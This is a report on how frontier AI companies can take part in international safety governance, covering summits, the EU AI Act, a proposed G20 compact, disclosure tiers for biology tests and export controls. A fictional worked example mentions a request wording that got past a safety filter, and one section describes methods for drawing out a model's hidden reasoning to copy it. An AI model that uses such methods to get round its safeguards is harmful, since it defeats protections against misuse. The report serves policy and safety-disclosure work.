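# How frontier AI companies can take part in international safety governance

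## The international processes and what they ask of developers

International AI safety governance is the collection of summits, reporting schemes, expert panels, testing institutes and laws through which governments try to manage the risks of advanced AI across borders. It focuses mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train such models, and "developer" below means any company that does. The effort took its present shape in November 2023, when Britain convened the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. There is still no world regulator for AI, and most of what governments ask of developers internationally is voluntary. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which applies to any developer that offers a model on the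 EU market, wherever the company is based.

### Why governments and developers need each other

A government that wants to assess a frontier model starts with very little of what it needs, because the developer has the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which allow whoever holds them to run and alter it), the results of its own tests, and the staff who watched the model in training. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that, at least until the end of 2024, only a few nations and large companies had the money and data to build such models. They conclude that governing these models requires close and continuous work with industry. Even developers do not fully understand their models. For example, the quality of the computer code that language models could write surprised the companies that had trained them.

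Public testing bodies are also small. The US has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI). The US body receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of what AISI receives, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story in La Nación from the end of November 2026.

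In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British institute's founding document, the UK government argued that only governments can run tests on national security questions, because such tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. A company can ask its model about weapons, but it may be unable to check how dangerous the answer is. The government's second reason for state testing was that developers' own safety research follows no common standard of quality or consistency.

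Developers also have commercial reasons to want common rules. Kerry and colleagues note that aligned approaches to risk help companies build for a global market, since a firm can prepare one set of tests and documents instead of several. Some developers have gone much further. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published principles for AI legislation in November 2026. They include risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. OpenAI released its own proposal for international standards in September, as Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new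 ways to track*. These are the companies' stated positions, and a company that expects to meet a rule easily also gains when its rivals have to meet it.

### Five things a process can ask for

The forums differ a lot in form, but they ask companies to do five things. A developer can **sign** a public pledge, **report** on its risk management in a document that others can read, and **give access** to its models so that outsiders can test them. It can also **notify** a government or another company when something has gone wrong or is about to, and **advise** the people who draft assessments, standards or laws, contributing both staff and knowledge.

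These requests differ greatly in how much sensitive information a company has to reveal. A signature reveals no technical information. A report reveals what the developer chooses to include, and an incident notice may describe a weakness that can still be exploited. Access to a model can reveal the most, because testers may learn what it can do before the public or any competitor knows. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from such access, because governments want the information most when it is also most valuable to a thief or a rival.

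### The processes in turn

The international AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI safety. Few later texts have been signed by both countries. South Korea co-hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, where companies signed their own safety pledges. France hosted the third, named the "AI Action Summit", in Paris in February 2025, and the US and Britain declined to sign its closing statement. India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026, and Switzerland is due to host the next in Geneva in 2027. Each host government sets its own agenda, and the emphasis has moved from safety towards investment and access. The summits have no staff or powers between meetings, but they bring heads of government and chief executives together on fixed dates, and companies have tended to make their pledges around those dates.

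Japan started the non-binding **G7 Hiroshima process** in 2023, when it chaired the G7 group of rich democracies. The G7 published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Companies can choose to report by answering a common questionnaire run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body that does policy research and sets standards for its mostly wealthy members.

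**The UN panel and Global Dialogue.** In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the two AI bodies called for in the Global Digital Compact, a broad text on technology that it adopted in 2024. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on what AI does and what risks it brings. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and others, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body has regulatory power, and companies take part by supplying evidence and speaking when invited. Some governments want the UN to do more. In September 2026, more than 20 leaders, including those of Finland and Norway, called for mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders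 call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

**The network of institutes.** An AI safety or security institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Several countries founded one after Bletchley, and in November 2024 the institutes formed a network with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They compare methods and run joint test exercises. The network has no contract with developers and no right to access their models. Companies that give access give it to a national institute, usually under a voluntary agreement. The network matters to those companies mainly because it may let one institute use another's results.

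**The EU AI Act and its code of practice.** Since August 2025, the Act has placed legal duties on providers of general-purpose models. The duties are heavier for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps, a rough measure of the computing used to train it). The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission that the model meets this threshold, test the model, manage its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, since August 2026, impose fines. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and which was published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still show that it complies with the Act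 in some other way.

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, a 2024 treaty, binds the states that ratify it and affects companies only through national law.

| Process | Who convenes it | Does it bind developers? | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, Bletchley (2023) to New Delhi (2026) | A different host government each time | No | Sign; advise |
| Hiroshima process | The G7, with the OECD | No | Report |
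| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly | No | Advise |
| Network of AI institutes | Its member governments | No | Give access, through a national institute; advise |
| EU AI Act | The EU; the Commission enforces it | Yes, for models on the EU market | Report; give access on demand; notify |
| EU code of practice | The European Commission | Only through the Act | Sign; report; give access; notify |
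| Manchester Compact | The UK, as G20 president in 2027 | Not yet agreed | Report, give access and notify, as proposed |

Whether having so many forums is a weakness is disputed. Kerry and colleagues think the spread is healthy and call attempts to merge the forums premature. They compare it to the internet, which has no central governing body and where other paths stay open if one fails. The argument is persuasive for learning, since different forums can try different things, but weaker for enforcement. Several overlapping voluntary processes do not create a single obligation, and a company that finds one forum's request awkward can point to something easier it has already done in another.

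### Where things stand in December 2026

The newest item in the table is a proposed "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree the compact during Britain's presidency, which includes a leaders' meeting in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. His immediate reason was a letter from AISI. The institute said it was highly uncertain, but believed that on the present course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It was particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter on the "significant limitations"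 of current safety techniques.

Burnham's office set out four guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers share their knowledge of the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents promptly.
- Experts from outside the companies are able to verify how developers handle those risks.
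- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Only the second and third specify clearly what a company would have to do, which is to report, notify and give access. A developer that sells a frontier model in Europe already has legal duties of all three kinds. The compact could extend such duties to countries and companies that the EU Act does not cover.

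Its legal force is an open question. Britain has chosen to seek international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), so it has no domestic statute to offer as a model. In October, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said explicitly in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements. It wants to work with industry to develop best practice that could later feed into formal standards. Downing Street promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

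Expectations for Miami are low. Officials foresee no separate session on technology, and the British plan to raise the four principles in private, according to Politico reporting relayed by the Greek outlet enikos.gr in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Jonathan Black, a former British G20 negotiator, expects the detailed talks only in 2027, but Burnham told the committee that November 2027 would be too late. Some people in the British government describe two stages: first, standards that AI companies could largely police themselves, and then a formal agreement on regulation, which the US, China or both would probably resist. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs the all-party parliamentary group on AI, said the four principles need a great deal more work.

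The American position is the largest obstacle. At the APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", and added that the US would not allow anything to "control or stifle" what he calls superintelligence. He also said that the technology had "some bad elements" that called for careful management (The Daily Jagran, 2026), so his objection to international control leaves room for American safeguards. Before a G20 ministers' meeting in North Carolina in September, a White House official had already said that the US would press members not to create new bodies for governing AI (Stan, 2026). Canada had signalled that it would argue for more weight on public trust and safety. The ministers adopted a consensus statement whose subjects include AI, research, intellectual property, workforce development and supply chains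 (*G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology*, 2026).

The G20 cannot compel anyone, but Stan argues that its wording still matters because national governments cite it when they act at home. If so, the American effort to keep oversight bodies out of G20 texts is more useful to the United States than the group's lack of powers would suggest.

China's government publicly calls for international cooperation on AI. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and warned that unequal access could create new historical injustices. He has offered developing countries help with AI and proposed an open-source community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. At home, Beijing runs a centralised system with strict rules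 on content and algorithms. Xi's offer is mostly about who gets to use AI and who has a say in its rules. The Daily Jagran's account of the offer contains nothing on outside testing or incident reports, the parts of the British plan that would place demands on developers. Washington and Beijing also hold direct talks on AI outside the G20.

Burnham has responded to this division by presenting Britain as an "honest broker" with ties to the EU, the US and China, a phrase he used in September, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, agrees that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control, but argues that it needs both the US and China to take part. A compact without them could still cover its signatories, but it would leave out the governments with the most direct authority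 over most frontier developers.

Developers have continued to take part. Two days before he spoke to the committee, Burnham telephoned Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, to ask what they were seeing in their own research. On 4 December executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia went to Buckingham Palace for the launch of King Charles's Dumfries House Principles. Under the principles, developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation. Taking part in this way takes little of a company's time and is poor evidence of what it would accept in a binding text.

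### Required, promised, practised, proposed

There is not yet a code of best practice that all governments and developers accept, and in October 2026 AISI was still explaining how it hoped to help write one. Advice to developers therefore mixes legal duties with good intentions, often in the same paragraph. From here on, this report uses four labels to distinguish them.

A practice is *required* if a law in force compels it, and the label is always given with the place where that law applies. For example, reporting serious incidents to the European Commission is required for the most capable models on the EU market. A practice is *promised* if developers have publicly committed to it, as with the Seoul safety pledges. It is *practised* if at least one developer is on record as doing it, whether or not anyone made it promise to. Letting AISI test models is practised, and the institute has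 now been doing this work for three years. Anything that exists only as a recommendation, including the Manchester Compact, is *proposed*, whoever makes the recommendation.

One practice can carry several labels. Incident reporting is required in the EU and proposed for the G20, and a company may have promised it elsewhere in weaker terms. The most common gap is between what companies promise and what they practise, because a pledge records what a company was willing to say at the time, and only its later conduct shows whether it kept the pledge. The labels also don't show whether a practice reduces risk, since a legally required report can be useless and an untried proposal may work better.

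## Deciding what to share, with whom, and what to hold back

Before a developer reports, notifies or gives access, it has to decide what to leave out. Most discussions of that decision start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom sorts hazards partly by the form the information takes, and three forms come up constantly in AI safety. A *data hazard* is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that can be harmful even without details. For example, proof that a nuclear bomb was possible helped anyone who wanted to build the next one. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public. Attackers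 have many options to search through, and a defender who publicly discusses a worrying one shortens the search.

Because of attention hazards, the fact that information is already on the internet does not settle whether a developer may publish it. Bostrom still thought that the best response to an information hazard was, in many cases, to ignore it, because information brings large benefits and ignorance has its own dangers. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information backfire, since an adversary who notices them learns that the secret is worth having.

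### Four kinds of harm

Companies often call everything they withhold "sensitive", but sharing it can cause four different harms. A working biological protocol helps someone hurt the public, and nobody can take it back once it is shared. Training methods help rivals, which mainly hurts the company but becomes a safety problem if the rival is careless. Details of an unpatched flaw weaken safeguards, the measures that keep people from misusing or stealing a model and keep the model within its instructions, but only until the developer fixes the flaw. Details of where the model weights are stored and who can access them weaken the company's security against theft, and hardly any honest reader needs them.

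*Capability leakage* is disclosure that helps others build or misuse a dangerous or commercially decisive capability. It includes both help with misuse and help to rivals, which call for different precautions. A company should be most reluctant to share training methods with a rival, but it has good reason to tell a rival about a flaw, because the rival's own model may well have the same one. A government institute doesn't sell products, so commercial harm is a poor reason to withhold a document that the institute will keep confidential. When a company says a result is too sensitive to share, others should therefore ask which of the four harms it is worried about.

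### Sorting what a developer holds

A developer can sort most of its material by asking how much an item would change what the recipient does, and how much harm it would cause if it spread beyond the recipient. The estimate of harm has to assume a leak, because documents do leak. The table applies both questions to the main things a developer holds. The sorting is a proposal, and individual results can move an item up or down.

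| Material | Value for safety | Harm if it spreads | Widest sensible audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold verdict: whether the model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability | High, because it shows which precautions are due | Low | The public |
| Aggregate test scores | High, if a human comparison comes with them | Low | The public |
| Test methods | High for other testers | Low in outline, higher in detail | Outline for the public; detail for other developers and institutes |
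| Test items | Moderate; a few samples usually suffice | High in biology, and publication also spoils the test | One harmless sample for the public; the rest for an institute |
| Transcripts of the model's answers | High for anyone checking a result | High | An institute; the most dangerous for a cleared official |
| Safeguard designs | High for other developers | Moderate, because attackers study them | General design for the public; detail for developers and institutes |
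| Training details | Low for most recipients | High, mostly commercial | The company, with answers to an institute's specific questions |
| Model weights | Low for most recipients, who can test a model without holding it | Severe and permanent | The company |

Companies can often share the most useful information while holding back the most dangerous. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on modelling AI risks thought the structure of a risk model, meaning which steps lead to harm and how they connect, would often help others more than its raw numbers. They considered the numbers more sensitive and hard to apply in other settings. Some participants also wanted the amount of detail each recipient gets to depend on its security clearance and legal mandate.

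Deciding who should see transcripts is harder than it looks because they can be used for **distillation**, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller versions, but outsiders also distill models without permission. *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the main methods. Copiers mainly want the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Companies usually hide this reasoning from users, but copiers can craft questions that draw it out, submit their own reasoning for the model to improve, or have the model grade an answer and explain the marking in full. The copy may gain the original's abilities without its safety measures.

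A careful evaluator would ask for full transcripts on hard science problems, but these are also good training data for someone trying to copy the model. The Forum notes that the copier's success depends partly on how many outputs it collects and how much computing power it has, so a few dozen transcripts carry much less risk than an open archive. Companies could let evaluators read everything but take little away. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest limiting what outside evaluators can take off the premises, vetting them, and requiring a cooling-off period before they join a competitor.

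Withholding documents does little to stop someone who copies a model by paying for access and asking it millions of questions. Developers have begun to treat such copying as a shared problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to exchange information about copying linked to China, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank.

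### The Forum's tiers for biology

The most detailed published scheme for matching information to audience is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. The tiers are *proposed* and reflect "preliminary thinking" across those firms after discussions with experts. They cover results from three kinds of biological test: benchmarks (fixed sets of questions), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) and uplift studies (comparisons of how well people perform a task with and without a model). The tiers follow a precautionary rule that information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create a hazard there.

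| Tier | Audience | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; scientific domain; methods in outline, and in full for public benchmarks; participants' expertise; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; public benchmark results; limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers, other developers and key vendors | Fully specified threat models\*; methods in depth; detailed interpretation of results\*; how testers enhanced the model\* |
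| 3 | Those who have to act on the risk, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

Eight of the 18 items have an asterisk, which means their tier can depend on the result. For example, a report should normally name the model it tested, but not if the test showed that the model was easy to exploit and could add seriously to biological risk. A fully specified threat model sets out who might do what, and by which steps. The Forum places it in tier 2, but would keep it mostly private if the potential harm were very large.

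Some of the detailed rules are more useful than the tiers. A public benchmark report should include one example question, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed. Details of a specific vulnerability can be shared more widely once the developer has patched it, or after a preset time such as 12 months. A warning can go to tier 2 immediately if it leaves out which model is vulnerable and how.

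The experts disagreed about enhancements, which include extra training and software tools that let a model show its full ability. Many wanted developers to publish these, because a low score means little if the testers barely tried. Others feared that the same details would help an attacker get more out of the model. The Forum left them in tier 2 and suggested that developers might publish the hours spent or the general approach.

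The scheme's handling of bad news deserves the most suspicion. Some experts told the Forum that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check the claim and a model without the ability gives an attacker little to use. If a model crosses a capability threshold, researchers may choose to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something like an overall risk level. Each practice is sensible on its own, but together they mean that the public learns much less when a model is found to be dangerous. A better rule would make the verdict, the total score and the human comparison public in both cases, and vary only the amount of detail.

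The Frontier Model Forum said it would refine the tiers, but its *Publications* page listed no revised version in September 2026, and no equivalent for cyber or nuclear tests. The member firms do exchange warnings about threats and dangerous capabilities under a separate arrangement, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page describes.

### What cybersecurity does differently

Software companies have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days. The Forum's rule on patched vulnerabilities follows the same pattern.

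Disclosing a dangerous AI ability differs from disclosing a software flaw in two important ways. First, the knowledge that lets a model help a vaccine researcher may also help an attacker, and a developer can't patch a stolen copy of the weights, so some findings have no natural publication date. Second, the person who finds a software flaw is often independent of the vendor, and the deadline gives the vendor a reason to act. A developer that tests its own model is both finder and vendor, and also decides when to publish. The Forum's 12 months are only an example, and nobody outside the company can start the countdown.

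The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) covers only how far a recipient may pass information on. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains its labels. TLP:RED restricts information to the individuals who receive it. TLP:AMBER allows sharing within the recipient's organisation and with its clients where they need to know, while TLP:AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the professional community, and TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. The labels rely on trust and have no legal force of their own.

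The Forum's tiers specify who may receive information but not what recipients may do with it. This gap matters because the "trusted network" includes vendors and competing developers. A traffic-light label on the cover page would fill it with little effort, and would help most when information crosses borders, because each government has its own system for marking secret documents. Such labels are already routine in cybersecurity, and this report *proposes* adding them to AI test results.

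### Where the law decides

Sometimes the developer has no choice about what to share, because export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. The US Export Administration Regulations, for instance, restrict technology for producing listed pathogens, and an email or a conversation can count as an export. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count, unless that person is a permanent resident or has similar protection. The EU and Britain have their own controls. Whether a model's answer to a laboratory question falls under such rules depends on what the answer contains, so lawyers have to read the transcripts.

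The American rules mostly don't cover published information, so a developer may need a licence to privately send an allied government's institute technology that would fall outside the rules if it were public. Developers should therefore apply for licences early, before a test produces a finding they urgently need to share. The law on model weights has been less stable. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most capable closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

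Researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish what they find, may inadvertently break national security laws or the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They often test AI on harmless stand-in tasks instead, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. The results are much easier to send abroad, but they are less direct evidence about weapons.

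The state that classified **classified material** sets the rules for sharing it. A company can discuss the material only with people who have the right clearance and a need to know. It cannot send the material to a foreign institute, even a friendly one, because only a government can pass it to another government. Nuclear weapons design is a special case in the United States, where the law treats information about it as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. A developer that tests a model on nuclear questions without government help could therefore create a document that its own staff cannot legally keep.

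**Trade secrets** are less of an obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. In both American and EU law, information is a trade secret if it is commercially valuable because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Publishing the information ends that status, but sharing it under a confidentiality agreement normally does not, so trade secrecy is a reason to choose the audience carefully and rarely a reason to refuse an institute altogether. The EU's AI Act requires developers to hand over documents on demand, but it also binds officials to protect trade secrets. Sharing still carries some legal risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that once a company has shared board minutes and incident reports, they may become open to compelled disclosure in legal proceedings.

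### One test result, written four times

Suppose a fictional American developer, Northmere, tests a new model on 120 private questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures in virology. Without safeguards, the model answers 73 correctly, or 61%. Twelve virologists with internet access average 38%. The questions cover eight topics. On Topic F, which concerns a dangerous organism, the model gets eight of nine right. Testers also find that one way of wording requests gets past the safety filter in 14 of 200 attempts. Northmere decides to fix the filter before releasing the model.

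The cleared official, who works on biological defence for Northmere's own government, hears first and gets the most:

> Our new model has reached our biology threshold. Topic F of the test concerns the organism named in the annex. The model answered eight of nine questions correctly, including two that our experts thought required hands-on experience. The annex contains the questions, the answers and the wording that defeats our filter. Does this change your view of who could carry out such work?

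Northmere removes the weights, training details and commercial plans, none of which would help the official answer that question. It keeps the organism's name because the official can compare it with intelligence that Northmere will never see. Northmere sends the text over a secure government system. The official's reply may be classified, in which case Northmere cannot pass it on to anyone abroad.

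An institute in an allied country has a different job. It has to advise its own government on whether the model is safe to release there, and it may want to repeat the test:

> Without safeguards, the model answered 61% of our virology questions correctly, compared with 38% for experts. It has reached our biology threshold. We attach scores for eight topics, the marking guide and twelve sample questions with harmless organisms in place of the real ones. The model did best on Topic F, whose details we cannot yet send. One method got past our filter in 14 of 200 attempts. Once we have fixed the filter, we will send you the method so that you can check the fix.

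Northmere takes out the organism and the Topic F answers because its lawyers think sharing them may require an export licence, and it applies for one. It can send the filter-breaking wording later, since the institute can already judge from the success rate how serious the problem is. Northmere also tells the institute where it has left something out, so that the institute doesn't mistake a partial report for a complete one.

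The version for another developer is much shorter:

> Our next model has reached our biology threshold on a private laboratory test. Its score rose most when we let it search the literature and revise its answers, so a test without those tools may understate what your model can do. Filters that screen each message separately can miss a request spread over several. Could you check whether yours do? This message is marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT.

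The competitor can act on both warnings without the questions, the organism or the working prompts. Northmere also leaves out the exact score, the release date and how it trained the model, because these would mainly help the competitor plan its own launch.

The public text comes last, in the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards:

> Without safeguards, the model answered 61% of 120 private virology questions correctly (95% confidence interval 52–70%). Twelve virologists with internet access averaged 38%. The model has reached our biology threshold. Before release, one method got past our filter in 14 of 200 attempts. After we fixed the filter, the same method failed in all 200 attempts. We have removed the questions, the organisms and the scores by topic, because they would show where the model helps most. A government institute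 has read a fuller report, and its statement follows.

The company leaves out the scores by topic because they would create an attention hazard, even though a list of eight percentages looks harmless. It includes the filter's failure because a card that gave only the second result would be accurate but would hide how the safeguards performed before the repair. All four versions give the same verdict, and although some leave out details, none contradicts another.

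### When "hazard" hides a bad result

A developer could follow every step above and still withhold bad news by calling it a "hazard". Bostrom himself raised this problem, writing that "secrecy breeds corruption" and that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

No one seems to have published a count of how often system cards redact material, or of the reasons they give, but there is some evidence on what they omit. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a checklist for chemical and biological tests. All three reports failed to meet seven of the 23 criteria. For instance, none included a sample question. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons without giving an example,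 so readers could not tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. The questions may have been too hazardous to publish in full, but Reed and colleagues note that a developer can usually redact the dangerous words and keep the rest, as OpenAI had done before.

The danger of disclosure cannot explain some of the other gaps. The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts, even though an average expert score would be no use to a terrorist. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although for one test the human score came from a harder version. An ordinary choice of method can also hide progress. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in an easy multiple-choice format.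 When the test's makers later used a harder format, which they recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. This is no sign of concealment, because OpenAI had disclosed the format it used and the recommendation came after its report.

The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse. They date from spring 2025, and practice may have changed since. *Silent Revision* (2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, the policies that specify which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Readers could not identify two-thirds of the important changes from the developer's own account, and those changes tended to loosen the rules. The study makes no claim about intent, but caution or haste alone would not obviously explain why the omitted changes leaned that way.

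Developers also withhold safety research, which can do more damage than publishing a system card that lacks detail. If one company finds a better way to make models safe and keeps it secret, users of other companies' models don't benefit. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay in an online forum, calls this "safety hoarding" and suggests several motives. A company might want to be known as the only safe one, to be ready before its rivals when regulation tightens, or to avoid questions about why it doesn't use an expensive safeguard it invented.

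The essay's evidence is mostly anecdotal. One former OpenAI employee wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished, and another said he had met resistance to research that drew attention to extreme risks. A current OpenAI researcher replied that the company does publish most of its work on such risks. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers on generative AI. Two Anthropic researchers said their company is generally willing to publish but does not publish everything. The essay concludes that lack of time and the effort of writing papers probably account for most of the unpublished work, and that some findings, such as methods for defeating safeguards, should stay private. That is a fair reading. The accounts show that commercial motives sometimes keep safety work private, but not how often.

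One reply to the objection is to say openly what is missing and why. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires this. Developers may redact published safety documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes more broadly that reports explain their disclosure policy and address tests whose results never appeared, which a redaction notice does not reveal. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, would add a rule on who decides that something is hazardous, a public log of withheld items, a date for reviewing each one, and a right to contest the decision. These additions are only proposals, but the review date is worth adopting soon because it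 takes little effort and would let outsiders know when to expect a review, which they currently can't.

The other reply is to let an outsider read the full text. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), the standard behind the checklist above, recommends that a developer omit hazardous details from the public report, give them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and print that body's statement. The independent body can then check the evidence the public can't see. Charnock and colleagues would go further for evaluators who work inside a company. The developer would get a narrow right to redact sensitive information from the evaluators' report, but the evaluators would keep control of the text and tell readers whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

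How well this works depends on what the outsider gets to see. The practice is *promised*, but weakly, because current promises leave companies largely free to decide what to share. Google DeepMind's framework says it "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework half marks on this point because the company chooses what the information includes and does not commit to publishing evaluation reports.

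Private checking also has critics among the people who do it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, warns that a focus on closed-door tests by a few chosen organisations neglects the benefits of openness. METR thinks that the public, which bears the risk, deserves to know what a company is doing about it. Sharing information privately is therefore a poor substitute for publishing it when a company can safely do so. A company can almost always include a verdict, a total score and a comparison with human experts in the system card.

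## Taking part in talks, scientific assessments and standards work

In a meeting, a developer's staff have to judge within seconds whether an answer reveals too much, sometimes in front of competitors or foreign officials, whereas they can check a written report before sending it. They still have good reason to attend, because governments and scientists use these meetings to work out which risks matter and what counts as an adequate test. No law obliges a developer to join international talks. Taking part is *practised*, but most of the advice on doing it well is only *proposed*.

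### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In **track 1** talks, officials represent their governments and can commit them. In **track 2** talks, scientists, company staff, former officials and other private citizens speak for themselves. **Track 1.5** talks are also unofficial, but serving officials join them without formally representing their governments.

At track 1 talks, company staff usually stay outside the room and brief their own government's delegation. They can explain how a model behaved in training or whether a proposed test would work, which few officials know first-hand. At track 1.5 talks, before any government has to endorse an idea, they can tell officials from several countries whether a company could carry it out. At track 2 talks, they can suggest a compromise that an official would have to disown, or discuss the weaknesses of current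 safeguards without embarrassing a government. They cannot make promises on behalf of a state in any of these tracks.

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) gives the fullest advice on track 2 talks about AI. It is written for organisers, but much of it helps a company decide which invitations to accept. It recommends treating a meeting as joint problem-solving instead of negotiation, and spending time on technical questions, which more often have a right answer. A neutral venue such as Singapore or Switzerland helps, as do participants from third countries, who make the event look less like a contest between the United States and China. Participants should be free to use what they hear without revealing who said it, and organisers should consider publishing a summary afterwards.

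Much of this advice is based on older meetings, especially the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began discussing nuclear arms control in 1957. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States partly because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom Americans saw as friendly to communism. A developer that pays for a dialogue about how governments should treat developers would invite similar suspicion. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that their analogies are imperfect and that they had little experience of AI safety dialogues.

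Guest and colleagues also describe ways a dialogue could do harm. Participants might leave more excited about powerful AI than worried about it. Meeting a rival's experts might damage their reputations at home, or lead officials to suspect them of conducting their own foreign policy. Engineers might pass on knowledge that helps others build stronger models. Guest and colleagues suggest keeping military applications off the agenda, banning technical specifics and choosing participants who will respect the ban. They expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties, on average, than American ones. Company staff should assume that whatever they say may reach several governments, including their own.

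### Which subjects rivals can discuss

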